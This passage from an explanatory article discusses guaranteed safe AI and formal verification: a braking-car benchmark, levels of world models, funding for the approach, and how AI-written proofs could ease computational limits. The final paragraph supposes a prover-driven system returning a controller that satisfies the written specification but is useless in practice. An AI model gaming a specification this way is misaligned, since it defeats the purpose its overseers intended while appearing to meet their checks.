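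The braking benchmark tests this on a small scale. Dalrymple and colleagues rank a trained black-box simulator at level 1 of their six levels of world model, just above having none. The image surrogates that Akinwande and colleagues used in 2026 are this type of simulator, and Clark Barrett co-wrote both papers. The benchmark has a world model, a specification and a verifier, but it is weakest in the link between surrogate and camera, as the critics predicted.

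Both sides support verified software. Tegmark and Omohundro list secure computers and infrastructure among their first goals, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours such work but says it can't replace other work on AI safety. By early 2025, the British research agency ARIA was funding projects on guaranteed safe AI, but even some defenders of the approach accepted that it had no compelling demonstration yet.

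### What AI-written proofs would change

AI systems can now write long proofs that a computer checks. In 2025 a system from Harmonic produced machine-checked proofs for five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI can also help build verifiers. Vibecheck, a verifier built with AI help, came second in the 2026 competition.

AI systems could greatly reduce the practical part of the computational limit. An AI system might find a barrier certificate that engineers would have missed, or a way to split a problem into a thousand cases instead of a billion. Engineers could also have it redesign a controller until a short proof exists. The theorems would still hold, so some true properties would have no short proof.

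Proof-writing ability helps much less with the other two limits. Even a correct proof about the braking car doesn't cover a wet road if the model assumes a dry one. AI could suggest missing assumptions or design tests for them, but someone would still have to measure the brakes.

Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. A complete specification becomes more important as provers improve, because a system that searches for the controller that is easiest to verify could return one that meets the written specification but is useless in practice.
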